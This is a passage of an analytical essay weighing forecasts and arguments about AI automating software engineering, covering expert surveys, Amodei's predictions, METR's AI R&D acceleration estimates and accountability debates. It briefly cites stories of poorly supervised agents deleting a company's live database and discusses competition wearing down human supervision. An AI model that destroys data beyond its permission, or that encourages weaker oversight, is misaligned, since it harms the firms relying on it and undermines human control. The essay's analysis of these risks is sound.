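
Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would succeed, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21, though Levermore doesn't make this comparison. The researchers were good at estimating how many tasks would succeed, but on this measure they showed little skill at predicting which ones. Levermore's rounding may have made them look less skilled than they were.

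*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that included several new tasks in software and AI research. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, within a year, build a system that did it.

| Task, without further human help | Even odds by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
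| Build a website that takes payments, from a specification | 2028 | Probably met |
| Download an open language model and train it to do better on a chosen test | 2028 | Probably met |
| Find and repair a security flaw in an open-source project with over 100,000 users | 2033 | Probably met |
| Replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference | 2035 | Undecided |
| Carry out a new study and write a paper that such a conference could accept | 2042 | Undecided |

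The verdicts in the last column are inferences from what agents have done on similar work, since the coding tests described earlier didn't use these exact instructions. If the verdicts are right, the researchers were again too cautious about software. They were far too cautious about mathematics, where they gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem within 27 years and it took three.

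Their forecasts also depended heavily on how Grace and colleagues asked the question. Half of the respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a set probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a set year. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents forecast a 50% chance within 17 years with one wording and within 34 years with the other. Combining the answers to both wordings gave a date of 2047. When the question was about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

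In 2016, AI researchers predicted that their own job would be automated in 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied. In the 2023 survey, the predicted date was about 25 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, according to AI Impacts, which ran the surveys. Most other forecasts had not moved earlier since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who published the final version of the 2023 results in 2025, could compare forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the first survey, and 15 had moved later. When asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often named one in computing or mathematics. Many of them work in that category and may see the difficulties of their own jobs more clearly than those of other jobs.

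### Amodei's forecasts as he worded them

The best-known recent forecasts come from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, he said he expected AI to be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months.

The first deadline was therefore September 2025. Amodei didn't limit the claim to any company, and it was wrong for the software industry as a whole. In 2026, Google said that AI wrote 75% of its new code. The claim was closer to the truth at Anthropic, where Redwood Research estimated in late 2025 that AI wrote about half of the shared code and perhaps 90% of all useful code. Amodei's second forecast was that AI might be writing essentially all code by March 2026. Two months after that date, Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80% of its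 shared code. Amodei was right about the direction but too early on both dates, though his "may" makes the second forecast hard to score.

In the same interview, Amodei also made a longer-range forecast. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within two to four years AI would be able to do "anything you can do on a computer", including tasks that take people months. That period ends in March 2029, so the forecast is still unresolved.

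In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he extended his forecast from writing code to the whole job. *We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do* (Rahul M, 2026) quotes him as saying "I think… I don't know… we might be six to twelve months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end". The twelve months end in late January 2027. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help, so the forecast had not come true by early December and would need a very sudden change to do so.

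Others repeated Amodei's forecast in a stronger form. Small (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*, wrote that Amodei believed engineers "may soon be an extinct species". Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that they were six to twelve months from being "obsolete". Yet the engineers he described in Davos still had jobs, editing the model's code instead of writing their own. The forecast in the headlines is therefore much worse than the one he made.

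Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected, give or take "a year or two", though he might not have predicted "the specific direction of code". An error of that size is small for a ten-year forecast but several times the length of a three-to-six-month forecast.

### Marcus's bet on bug-free programs

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five things that AI would not be able to do by 2029. One was to reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language or by talking to a user who isn't an expert. Combining existing libraries wouldn't count. Marcus included the same task among the ten in a later bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, which runs until the end of 2027.

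AI hasn't met this condition. Anthropic's agents wrote a compiler ten times as long, but it had known faults, and the agents relied on existing tests rather than on a conversation with a user. The condition is also very strict. A programmer who leaves one fault per thousand lines is doing good work, but would still leave an average of ten in a 10,000-line program. If the faults were independent, the chance of leaving none would be about 1 in 22,000. AI could therefore match good engineers and take over most of their work, and Marcus could still win this part of the bet.

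Judges would also struggle to confirm a success, since neither tests nor proofs can rule out every bug. They could more easily settle a bet on whether users find fewer bugs in AI-written programs than in comparable human-written ones.

### Forecasts that are still open

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that every contributor now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development a great deal. Before the update, even the contributor who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at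 one company.

An expert panel expected a comparable milestone about two decades later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record on earlier forecasting questions, in 2047.

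Neither group gave a date for software engineering alone. The panel's milestone requires success in every such occupation, so one difficult profession could delay it for decades after software work was automated. Its members also answered in April and May, before much of the evidence that the AI Futures Project relies on appeared. But AI research involves a lot of programming, so a system that could replace the best researchers could probably do most software engineering too. It should be clear by the end of 2027 whether the AI Futures Project was right, but the panel's median dates are too far away to check its forecast soon.

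### When success changes the definition

Once a machine can do something that seemed to need intelligence, people often decide that it never did, a tendency called the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with the remark that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. In the standard example, many people regarded chess as a test of intelligence until a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and then came to see it as fast calculation.

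The meaning of "programming" has changed since the 1950s. Rich and Waters called automatic programming "a moving target" and noted that the term was quite appropriate for a compiler in the 1950s, but that nobody would have used it for one by 1992. By the original definition, machines had automated programming decades earlier.

A recent paper, *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*, calls writing code a "chore" and describes the real programming as deciding what a program should do and answering for that decision. On this view, each new tool has taken over a chore and left the real work alone. But if programming means whatever people still have to do, no tool could ever automate it, so the fact that none has is not evidence about the limits of tools.

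Changing a definition is sometimes justified. People learned from chess computers that playing chess well requires less general intelligence than they had thought. IBM's 1954 report already listed analysis as separate work with its own cost, so the distinction between coding and deciding what to code was not invented afterwards. Forecasters can avoid shifting definitions by naming the task before a machine can do it. For example, the prediction "Machines will build a working program from a shop owner's description, and she will need no programmer for a year" would keep the same meaning after machines had done it.

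### Whether one failed prediction says anything about the next

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success after *s* successes in *n* trials as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The table at the start of this section lists seven predictions of automation that were premature and none that succeeded, so the rule gives the next such prediction a 1 in 9 chance (11%) of success. But the table also lists five things that people thought were out of reach, and machines have since done all of them at least in part. The rule gives a 6 in 7 chance (86%) that machines will do the same with the next thing on that list.

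If one person now predicts near-complete automation of software work and another calls it impossible, the same arithmetic gives it a chance of 11% or 86%, depending on which list one uses. Part of the difference arises because something can miss its deadline and still happen later. The rest comes from choosing the cases after their outcomes were known, which breaks the rule.

The failed predictions are better evidence against a sudden loss of programming jobs than against further automation of the work. FORTRAN, fourth-generation languages and The Last One didn't replace programmers because they could carry out only the decisions that a person had already spelled out. That limitation applies much less to a model that can fill in missing details and generate clarifying questions. Forecasts that the number of programmers would fall also failed because demand for software grew so much, which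 doesn't depend on what the tools can do.

That sceptics were wrong about automating one task is weak evidence that they are wrong about the next. FORTRAN showed in 1957 that a machine could produce efficient code from a formula, but it took more than sixty years before machines could write programs from a description in English.

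## The arguments for and against near-complete automation

At the imaginary software firm, near-complete automation would mean people spend about half an hour on each change instead of 20 hours. Past forecasts don't settle whether firms will automate that much, because it depends on what models can learn to do and how much people will let them do.

### Four premises for near-complete automation

The argument that machines will soon do almost all software work has four premises:

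1. Computers can check code cheaply, so AI companies can train models on it at scale.
2. The length of the tasks that models complete keeps growing.
3. Specifying, reviewing and maintaining software are tasks of the same kind as coding.
4. AI speeds up the research that improves AI.

Models may have improved so fast at coding because code is easy to check. If the rest of software engineering is similar to coding, the methods that worked for coding should automate it too. If AI also speeds up its own development, this should take years rather than decades.

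Hardly anyone disputes that quick, automatic checking has helped. The central question, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America, is how far the gains carry over to work that no program can score. A programmer can test within seconds whether code calculates a discount correctly. A shop choosing between a discount and free delivery may need a year of sales to learn which was better, and would then have only one result. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Some skill does carry over, since Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving at work that is hard to score.

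METR's measurements support the premise about task length. If the 27-hour time horizon of November 2026 kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would pass a working year of 2,000 hours in autumn 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach that length in mid-2030. But in a real project that long, a programmer talks to users, takes corrections from colleagues and changes the plan several times. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, so a 2,000-hour horizon on them would leave it unclear whether a model could do such a project without colleagues or would still need a manager's comments every week.

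Several people have argued that some of the other work is like coding. Monperrus argues this about review, and the designers of AutoSW argue it about specification. Growth Acceleration Partners' *Human + AI in Software Development* reports that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has said that "coding is practically solved" and that the title of software engineer will soon disappear. BestHub's *When AI Accelerates Its Own Development, Where Do New Bottlenecks Appear?* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude's success rate on open-ended engineering tasks has risen to 76%. Developers also use agents for more than writing code. In the SWE-chat data, 19% of requests were for help understanding existing code and 13% were for new code.

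Nobody can work out what the shop owner wants by studying the code, the manuals or the tests, which is the objection to this premise. Near-complete automation doesn't require that, though, because the definition leaves half an hour per change for hearing what she wants. The premise has to hold only for the other 19 and a half hours, in which professionals turn her wishes into a maintained program. Much of that time goes into noticing which questions to ask her, and models are still unreliable at this.

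### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into a single index. Its models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

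METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve because companies use more computing to train them and because researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing. If each used to supply half of the progress and computing keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress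 to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2).

Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, and tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. The easiest discoveries also run out first, so she guesses that AI now has to do the equivalent of making each researcher about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. However, people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. The developers in METR's 2025 experiment thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

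Progress could keep accelerating if faster researchers build better models, which make researchers faster still. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also redacted most of the other evidence that METR found most informative.

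The blogger nostalgebraist explains the acceleration differently in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused the speedup. The rate of improvement in Anthropic's models rose by a similar factor in late 2025 and has been steady since, so Anthropic may have gained from the same change in training a year later.

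This is a serious objection, and the public figures can't rule it out. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. But if a single change in training caused the speed-up, Anthropic's progress should continue at about its present pace in 2027, whereas it should speed up again if AI's contribution to research is compounding.

METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". Its figures are for well-specified tasks. Even if research went ten times as fast and produced models that write perfect code, those models could still be wrong about how the shop wants to handle returned goods.

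### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay of June 2026 makes the fullest case against near-complete automation. Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into three layers and compare them to a sandwich:

- **Decide:** framing the problem, specifying the program and planning.
- **Execute:** designing and writing it.
- **Deliver:** testing, checking, integrating and maintaining it, and answering for the result.

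They argue that AI has already removed most of the labour from execution, the middle stage of the work, so making it instant and perfect would change little. Their main evidence is that the number of releases has risen far less than the amount of code. Some AI developers partly agree. According to BestHub's summary of an Anthropic paper, setting goals, validating results and keeping control become scarce as execution gets cheaper.

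Narayanan and Kapoor think deciding is hard to automate because it requires thinking about users, markets, an organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. They accept that AI will make more and more of these decisions. But once every competitor can delegate a decision to AI, making it well is no longer an advantage, and people move on to decisions that still give them one. If any agent can pick a sensible threshold for a discount, shops will compete on something else, such as whether to offer a subscription. Since software keeps getting more complex, they see no limit to this process.

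People have to be accountable for what they deliver, so they need a deep understanding of the code, the business and its surroundings.

Figures from Anthropic cast some doubt on how rigid these bottlenecks are. Kwa points out that if coding is half of the work and the rest is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can only double the amount of code. Anthropic's merged code rose eightfold, so the other work can't be a strict bottleneck on how much code the company produces, though it may still be a bottleneck on useful results. A comment on Kwa's analysis suggests that a team can now try more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

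The three layers are also less separate than the sandwich image suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor put testing, integration and maintenance in the "deliver" layer, but agents already do a good deal of this work. If agents take over the rest, only accepting responsibility will be left in that layer.

### What machines can't do and what people shouldn't hand over

In an earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, call their view a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Their case about software mixes all three:

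| Claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is too unreliable for teams to ship critical code they haven't fully tested and understood | Description of 2026 | Agents with very low failure rates on such code |
| When AI can make a decision, people move up to more valuable ones | Prediction | Companies that do as well or better without the human decisions |
| People should stay accountable even if the technical barriers go away | Prescription | Moral or practical arguments, but no measurement of what AI can do |

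Narayanan and Kapoor say that limited capability is not why the outer layers have resisted AI. They argue that society can choose to keep people in charge through norms, law and policy. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) praises their essay but sees the gap between programming and software engineering as a concrete way to understand how human and AI capabilities differ.

The paper's title says that AI "won't" replace software engineers. If models become reliable and make good decisions, that prediction will come true only if people follow the paper's recommendations. The outcome therefore depends less on any benchmark than on who has to be accountable, whether human decisions still add anything, and whether companies can afford to keep people in charge.

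### Whether accountability requires engineers

In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. They later fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to supervise the supplier properly, but they didn't fine any programmers.

Regulators could have fined the same bank and executive even if agents had done all the engineering. The shop owner is already accountable to her customers for a program she can't read. Accountability in this sense requires an owner or a manager, and an organisation needs very few of those.

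Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a person can't answer for something nobody understands. *Coding is NOT solved* (Ewerlöf, 2026) argues similarly that people can't hand their understanding over to AI, and that this understanding is the key to owning a program. The reply has some merit, because an executive who signs for a system that no one around her understands can be punished after a disaster but can do little to prevent one.

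People do take responsibility for things they don't understand, though, when somebody competent has checked them. The shop owner can't judge her wiring, so she relies on an electrician's certificate. An independent firm could test and certify programs that agents write, and an insurer could require such a certificate. Experts would then check products or agents, perhaps without reading individual changes. The number of experts the economy needs would depend on what courts, regulators and insurers accept as proper care.

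### If models make better decisions than people

It is fair to say that people have moved up to harder decisions since FORTRAN. The argument that this will continue is that software can always become more complex, so there will always be more decisions to make. But people won't necessarily make those decisions better than machines. If a model is better than a business owner at choosing discounts, products and a business strategy, moving from one of these decisions to the next still leaves her with one that the model makes better.

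Chess suggests that human help may stop being useful as AI improves. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a strong player working with a computer could improve on the computer's moves. Today's chess programs are so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. In business, people still add a lot. Epoch AI found that every piece of work its models produced needed revision, but those were the models of late 2026, and later ones may need less help.

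The owner would still make some decisions, however good the models became. She may want to close on Sundays, or keep an unprofitable product because her father introduced it. A model might predict these wishes, but it can't be more right about them than she is. These decisions don't require an engineer, though, and might take her a few days a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss at length what happens if models make better decisions than people at every level. Their remaining defence is their recommendation that people choose to stay in control anyway.

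### Whether competition wears down human control

Suppose two firms offer to make the same change for the shop. One has an engineer supervise the agent for three hours at $100 an hour, so its labour cost is $300. The other has someone glance at the result for half an hour, at a cost of $50. If the owner can't see any difference in quality, she will choose the cheaper firm, and the careful one will have to supervise less or lose its customers.

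Narayanan and Kapoor answer this objection by arguing that stories of badly supervised agents deleting a company's live database spread because such carelessness is unusual. They add that each story reminds others to be careful.

That may be true of spectacular accidents, but a gradual decline in supervision wouldn't make the news. The code review studies described earlier show people commenting less on each other's changes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say nobody can tell whether poorly supervised use of AI for high-stakes work is increasing, and they call this one of the most critical data gaps.

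Their better reply is that the law can bind all competitors at once. If every bank must have qualified people approve changes to its systems, no bank can undercut the others by doing without them. This works where a regulator licenses the companies in a market, but less well for a website that an agent could build from anywhere in the world. And if supervision becomes the largest remaining cost of software and accidents are rare, companies will have good reason to lobby to change the rules.

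### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

People who doubt near-complete automation often say that agents lack what employees know about their organisation, such as the phone call that led to a strange rounding rule. The technologist Alasdair Allan (2026) describes a further problem, the "supervision paradox", in *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*. Companies need experienced people to oversee agents, but relying on agents keeps juniors from developing the skills needed for oversight and organisations from keeping the background knowledge it requires.

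Supporters of near-complete automation reply that organisations are already bad at keeping this knowledge. Where 10% of staff leave each year, fewer than half of the people who took part in a decision are still there seven years later. An agent that reads the emails and the notes from every meeting could store the reason for each rule beside the code, where it would remain after those people leave.

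This answers the objection for decisions that companies make from now on, if employees accept having so much of their conversation recorded. It doesn't help with a thirty-year-old program whose programmers have retired, though a newly hired engineer would have the same problem. Some things will also stay unwritten because nobody wants them on file, such as the fact that a large customer threatens to leave every spring but never does. Somebody would still have to tell the agent about these things when they matter.

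### Failures that are rare but costly

A high success rate can hide an occasional disaster. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software and lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

Whether removing people saves money depends on how much a product's failures would cost. Suppose it saves 15 hours per change, worth $1,500. It is then worthwhile only if it adds less than $1,500 to the expected cost of failures. The probability of the worst failure can therefore rise by up to 7.5 percentage points per change for a shop that would lose $20,000, but by only 0.0015 percentage points for a bank that would lose $100 million.

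The shop can confirm from experience that it is within its limit much sooner than the bank can. After *n* changes without a disaster, one can be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below about 3/*n*. Even if people never caused disasters, 40 disaster-free changes would be enough for the shop, but the bank would need 200,000.

Defenders of automation can reply that nobody has shown people to be that reliable either, and that Knight Capital's mistake was a human one. Banks could also pool their records, so that 200 banks making 1,000 changes a year each would have enough data within a year. They could limit the damage by releasing each change to a few customers first. But if all 200 banks use the same model, one flaw in it could affect all of them in the same week, whereas their human teams are unlikely to all make the same mistake at once.

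### A shop's website, a bank and an aircraft

The two cases don't disagree equally about all software. The predictions in this table apply each argument to products that its defenders haven't discussed in detail:

| | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's website | The owner and her agents manage without a professional | The owner manages a simple site, but pays a professional for one that handles customers' money and data |
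| Bank's core system | Engineers' hours per change fall close to zero once agents fail as rarely as people | A team that understands the system stays, even if agents are that reliable |
| Aircraft control software | Agents write the code, tests and most of the safety evidence, and a few people approve it | Engineers stay in charge for as long as regulators require it |

Automating a simple website is relatively uncontroversial. Ewerlöf, who is sceptical of AI that works without supervision, lists personal software and prototypes among the few cases where nobody needs to read the code. A page with the shop's opening hours is close to this because the owner can check it herself, though she can't see whether strangers could read her customers' addresses. Many shops already leave card payments to a specialised company. If they can outsource the other risky parts too, fewer will need their own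 professional.

The predictions differ most for the bank. Its core system keeps the accounts and may contain decades of rules that nobody fully remembers. Agents that replace it can use the old system as a test oracle by running both versions on the same transactions. If the results differ in 0.01% of ten million transactions, there are 1,000 differences to explain. Each could be a new fault, an old fault that nobody had noticed, or a rule that somebody requested decades ago. Those who expect near-complete automation predict that agents will learn to sort most of these out and ask about the rest. Skeptics predict that the bank will still want its own people to understand the answers.

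Both arguments imply that the bank's engineers will stay as long as they are more reliable than agents. Evidence from a bank can show which argument is right only once its agents have become as reliable as its staff.

Aircraft control software is in some ways better suited to automation. Engineers write exact requirements for it and can test it in simulators. For decades, Airbus has automatically generated much of its flight-control code from engineers' diagrams. Large engineering teams remain, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, because writing code was never most of the work. Under US and European guidance, an aircraft system should fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can establish that by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so regulators also examine how the manufacturer specified, built and checked the software.

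Agents could produce much of that evidence, and formal proofs could strengthen it. But proofs and tests depend on the requirements being right. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The software largely did what its designers had specified. Because people made that mistake, the crashes don't show that requirements should be left to people alone, but they do explain why regulators want to question somebody about them. Both sides expect people to keep approving such software for many years, but they disagree about whether a few dozen people or a few thousand will work on it.

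### Supervisors of agents and users who commission software

Many people expect something between today's practice and near-complete automation. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, whose main job is to keep the machine under control while it does the heavy lifting. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* describes software engineers as mainly checking AI's work already. Simon Willison, a well-known developer, says supervising agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning.

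The crane comparison partly supports the case for near-complete automation, since one operator with a crane replaces many people with ropes. If supervision takes three hours per change at the imaginary firm, human labour has fallen by 85%, from 20 hours. Cutting supervision to half an hour would save only another two and a half hours, compared with the 17 already saved. A firm whose staff work like crane operators could therefore be quite close to near-complete automation, even though they would still call themselves engineers.

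Another intermediate position is that people who need software will commission it from agents themselves. Cherny expects titles such as "builder" or "product manager" to replace "software engineer". Narayanan and Kapoor bet against this but admit that the distinction may prove semantic, since people will spend more and more time getting computers to do new things, whatever their job is called.

People who commission a program can judge it only by what it does, so they miss faults that stay hidden until an attacker finds them or two clerks change the same record at once. How far this kind of work spreads will depend on whether agents and hosting companies can deal with these faults without the user's help.

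Supervising AI may also turn into simply telling it what to produce. A junior engineer in San Francisco, quoted by Growth Acceleration Partners, calls himself "basically a proxy to Claude Code" because his manager tells him what to do and he tells Claude. The manager could tell Claude directly unless the engineer adds something, such as noticing that the request is ambiguous or that the result would charge customers twice. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that kind of work to last.
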